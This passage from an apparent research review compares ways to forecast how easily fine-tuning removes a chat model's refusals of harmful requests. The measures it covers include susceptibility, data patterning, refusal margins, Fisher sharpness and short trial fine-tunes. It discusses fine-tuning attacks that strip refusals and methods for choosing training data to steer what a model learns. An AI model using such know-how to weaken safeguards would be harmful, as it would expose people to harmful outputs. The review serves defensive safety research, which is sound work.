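The strength of the tether matters a great deal. With the settings that Baker and colleagues used for a small language model (nβ = 30 and γ = 300), the two rates would be 0.06 and 0.10, so a fortyfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. With a strong tether, the estimate mostly measures the initial push from the new data, while with a weak one it measures how far the minimum would eventually move. The initial push may be more relevant to a short fine-tune. That push also depends on how the weights produce the outputs, so with a strong enough tether the uneven two-weight model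 would respond about 50 times as strongly as the even one. But researchers don't yet understand well how such settings affect the estimates in real networks.

### Expression and suppression in small models

So far, researchers have mainly used susceptibility to study a model's internal structure. Baker and colleagues varied the weights of one attention head at a time and used the resulting rise in the overall loss as the observable. Their new data consisted of a single token in its context.

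With this observable, the signs mean something different. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head that lower the token's probability also tend to raise the overall loss. The head therefore appears to support the token, which the researchers call expression. A positive value means that changes that raise the token's probability tend to raise the loss, so the head appears to work against the token, which they call suppression.

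The method was tested on a language model with three million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. The dominant pattern, which involved the boundaries between words, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The heads responded to this pattern in much the same way.

The next pattern divided the heads into two groups with opposite effects. One group, the induction circuit, helps the model copy the second token of an unusual pair when the pair appears again in a text. These heads expressed such repetitions and suppressed word endings, while the other heads did the reverse. The analysis identified the induction circuit in all four models trained from different random seeds. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the model's loss on each token, so they added information that the loss did not contain.

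These results show that parts of a trained network can work against one another without this showing in the loss. This is different from a balance between training examples, since one example can strengthen some heads and weaken others. The pattern that separated the induction circuit accounted for under 2% of the variation in either layer, so a similar pattern for refusal might be hard to find. However, the method can reveal structure that nobody was looking for. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same small model through training and discovered a structure associated with predicting spaces and line breaks.

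### Choosing data to get a chosen response

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards. With several observables and several possible changes to the data, the susceptibilities form a matrix:

change in observables = χ × change in data

A researcher who wants a particular change in the observables can then solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

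The team first tried this on the induction circuit. They multiplied the weight of the tokens most closely linked to the circuit by zero, one, two or four, and retrained the small language model four times at each setting. Multiplying by zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Larger multipliers made them form sooner, and models trained with a multiplier of four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

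A harder test used networks that classify strings of brackets. Every training string was consistent with two rules: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, or accept it only if the brackets are also properly nested. The rules give different answers on other strings, where a network that checks nesting scores close to 1 and a network that only counts brackets scores close to 0. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that should make networks less likely to learn one rule or the other. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. The average score was 0.31 with the original data, 0.004 with added strings chosen to discourage nesting, and 0.50 with strings chosen to discourage counting.

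The strings meant to discourage counting worked for an unexpected reason. They should have made the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the data constrain the weights. Instead, both solutions became simpler, the nesting solution more so. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method based on very small shifts. The same problem could arise in fine-tuning when a customer removes all the refusals at once.

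### Do internal measures transfer between training runs?

A general fragility meter would use measurements of any model to forecast how it would respond to further training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea in November 2026 on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97, which works like adding hours on a 97-hour clock.

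Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs and continued each one three times with a disturbance, which tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, and three times without. Truong paired each disturbed continuation with an undisturbed one that used the same data in the same order, so only the disturbance differed. The response was the difference in their log test loss 500 steps after the checkpoint.

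Reproducibility compares how much the response varies between checkpoints with how much it varies when the same checkpoint goes through the test again:

0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094) = 0.934

The response was a stable property of a checkpoint, at least over a short period. Repeats from the same checkpoint then drifted apart, and reproducibility (where 1 means perfect agreement) fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000.

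Truong then looked for signs of this response in the undisturbed network, using 15 measures of its weights, internal representations and gradients. Weight size, training loss and test loss predicted most of the variation in these measures. The remaining variation still helped predict whether a checkpoint would respond more or less strongly than others in its run, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.46 on runs left out when fitting the prediction.

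The measures failed to match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. Adding them to the weight size and losses seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%. But when Truong shuffled the information they added between runs, the typical improvement was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one. The test could reliably detect only a signal nearly eight times as strong as the one in the real measures, so a weak signal that transfers between runs may exist.

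This is discouraging for a measure of fragility that works across models, but not for one used within a single model. A developer could still learn how a model's internal measures relate to its fragility by following it through training. But a customer comparing models from two companies would need a common scale, and Truong did not find one even for tiny networks trained on the same task. However, the experiment disturbed the optimiser rather than the data, and modular addition may have unusual training dynamics.

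Cao and colleagues compared 15 fine-tuned versions of each of eight chat models using an internal score, called retention, calculated just before the answer begins. For each model, every version whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by ten points or more had lower retention than all the other versions. However, the score describes a model after fine-tuning, and comparing versions of the same model does not establish a cut-off that would work for all eight.

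### Comparing the candidates

Five measures have a reasonable claim to show fragility, and they differ greatly in cost.

| Measure | Main cost | What it misses | Tried on refusals in chat models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin | One pass through the model per harmful request | How fast the margin will fall | Yes |
| Cancellation ratio | One gradient per training example, and access to the original data | The size of the margin, and how strongly the gradients pull | Only related measures, such as cosines |
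| Fisher sharpness | Gradients on about 100 refusals | The direction of the new data, and later changes in curvature | Yes |
| Susceptibility | Thousands of dollars to map every attention head in a fairly small model | Responses to large changes in the data | No published case found |
| Short trial fine-tune | A few dozen training steps, then a safety test | Other datasets, settings and longer training | Yes, widely |

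The refusal margin takes the least computation to measure. *GradShield* (2026) uses a simple version, the score for beginning an answer with "I" minus the score for "Sure", because aligned models often open a refusal with "I". In three models, this gap began to fall when the attack success rate began to rise, so it gave little advance warning, unlike the alert in the toy model. This may be partly because "I" can also begin a helpful answer. Averaging over many requests can also hide a few whose margins are already close to zero.

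Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on 10,000 extra safety examples. Fisher sharpness would have been misleading here, because it made the model look far flatter than the original when the model was still fragile.

Springer and colleagues present their overlap score as a way to assess risk before deployment. But the score depends on how fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a customer has to fine-tune the model first, and could then test its refusals directly. A forecast based on the first few steps of fine-tuning might be more useful, but they did not test one.

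The cancellation ratio is more practical now that gradients take less computation. Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks of a model, which saves computation but would miss any conflict in earlier layers. They also tested how well gradients link insecure code to the harmful behaviour it causes. Their best result was 0.865, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it came from models that were already misaligned. Gradients may give a weaker signal before a model becomes misaligned.

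Baker and colleagues report that measuring susceptibility costs around $2,000 for a model with 410 million weights and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. Each figure covers all 384 attention heads at a single checkpoint. The cost rises with the number of parts studied, so measuring only the whole model's refusal margin should be far cheaper. The researchers see no major obstacle to using the method on models with ten billion weights, but no 2026 study appears to have applied it to refusals.

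A short trial fine-tune is the most direct test, because it measures the combined effects of conflict, curvature and the optimiser. With Guo and colleagues' settings, full fine-tuning on 100 examples takes only 25 steps. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of such trials, with both benign and hostile changes, and reports results for 21 open-weight models. Aligned and base models sometimes differed in how well they resisted these changes, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. A result for one model family may therefore not hold for another.

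One trial can also give the wrong impression of a single model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on safety varied with the model, the dataset and how they measured harm. Of the four models they tested on tasks with checkable answers, only the smallest became more harmful on average, and another became safer. On two of the datasets, the Qwen models' harmfulness scores fluctuated widely during training.

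Short trials can also understate the damage. If damage grows with the fourth power of time, as Springer and colleagues predict for the early stages, a trial one tenth as long would show only a ten-thousandth of it. Longer trials avoid this but cost more and may be less reproducible, as they were in Truong's experiment. Recording the refusal margin throughout would help, because the margin can fall well before the answers change.

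Researchers could also use trial fine-tunes to check the measures that take less compute. They could take several chat models with similar refusal rates, estimate the susceptibility of each model's refusal margin to Alpaca, and then fine-tune them all with the same settings. If the models with the most negative susceptibilities lost their refusals first, developers could use susceptibility as a warning sign before any customer trained the model.
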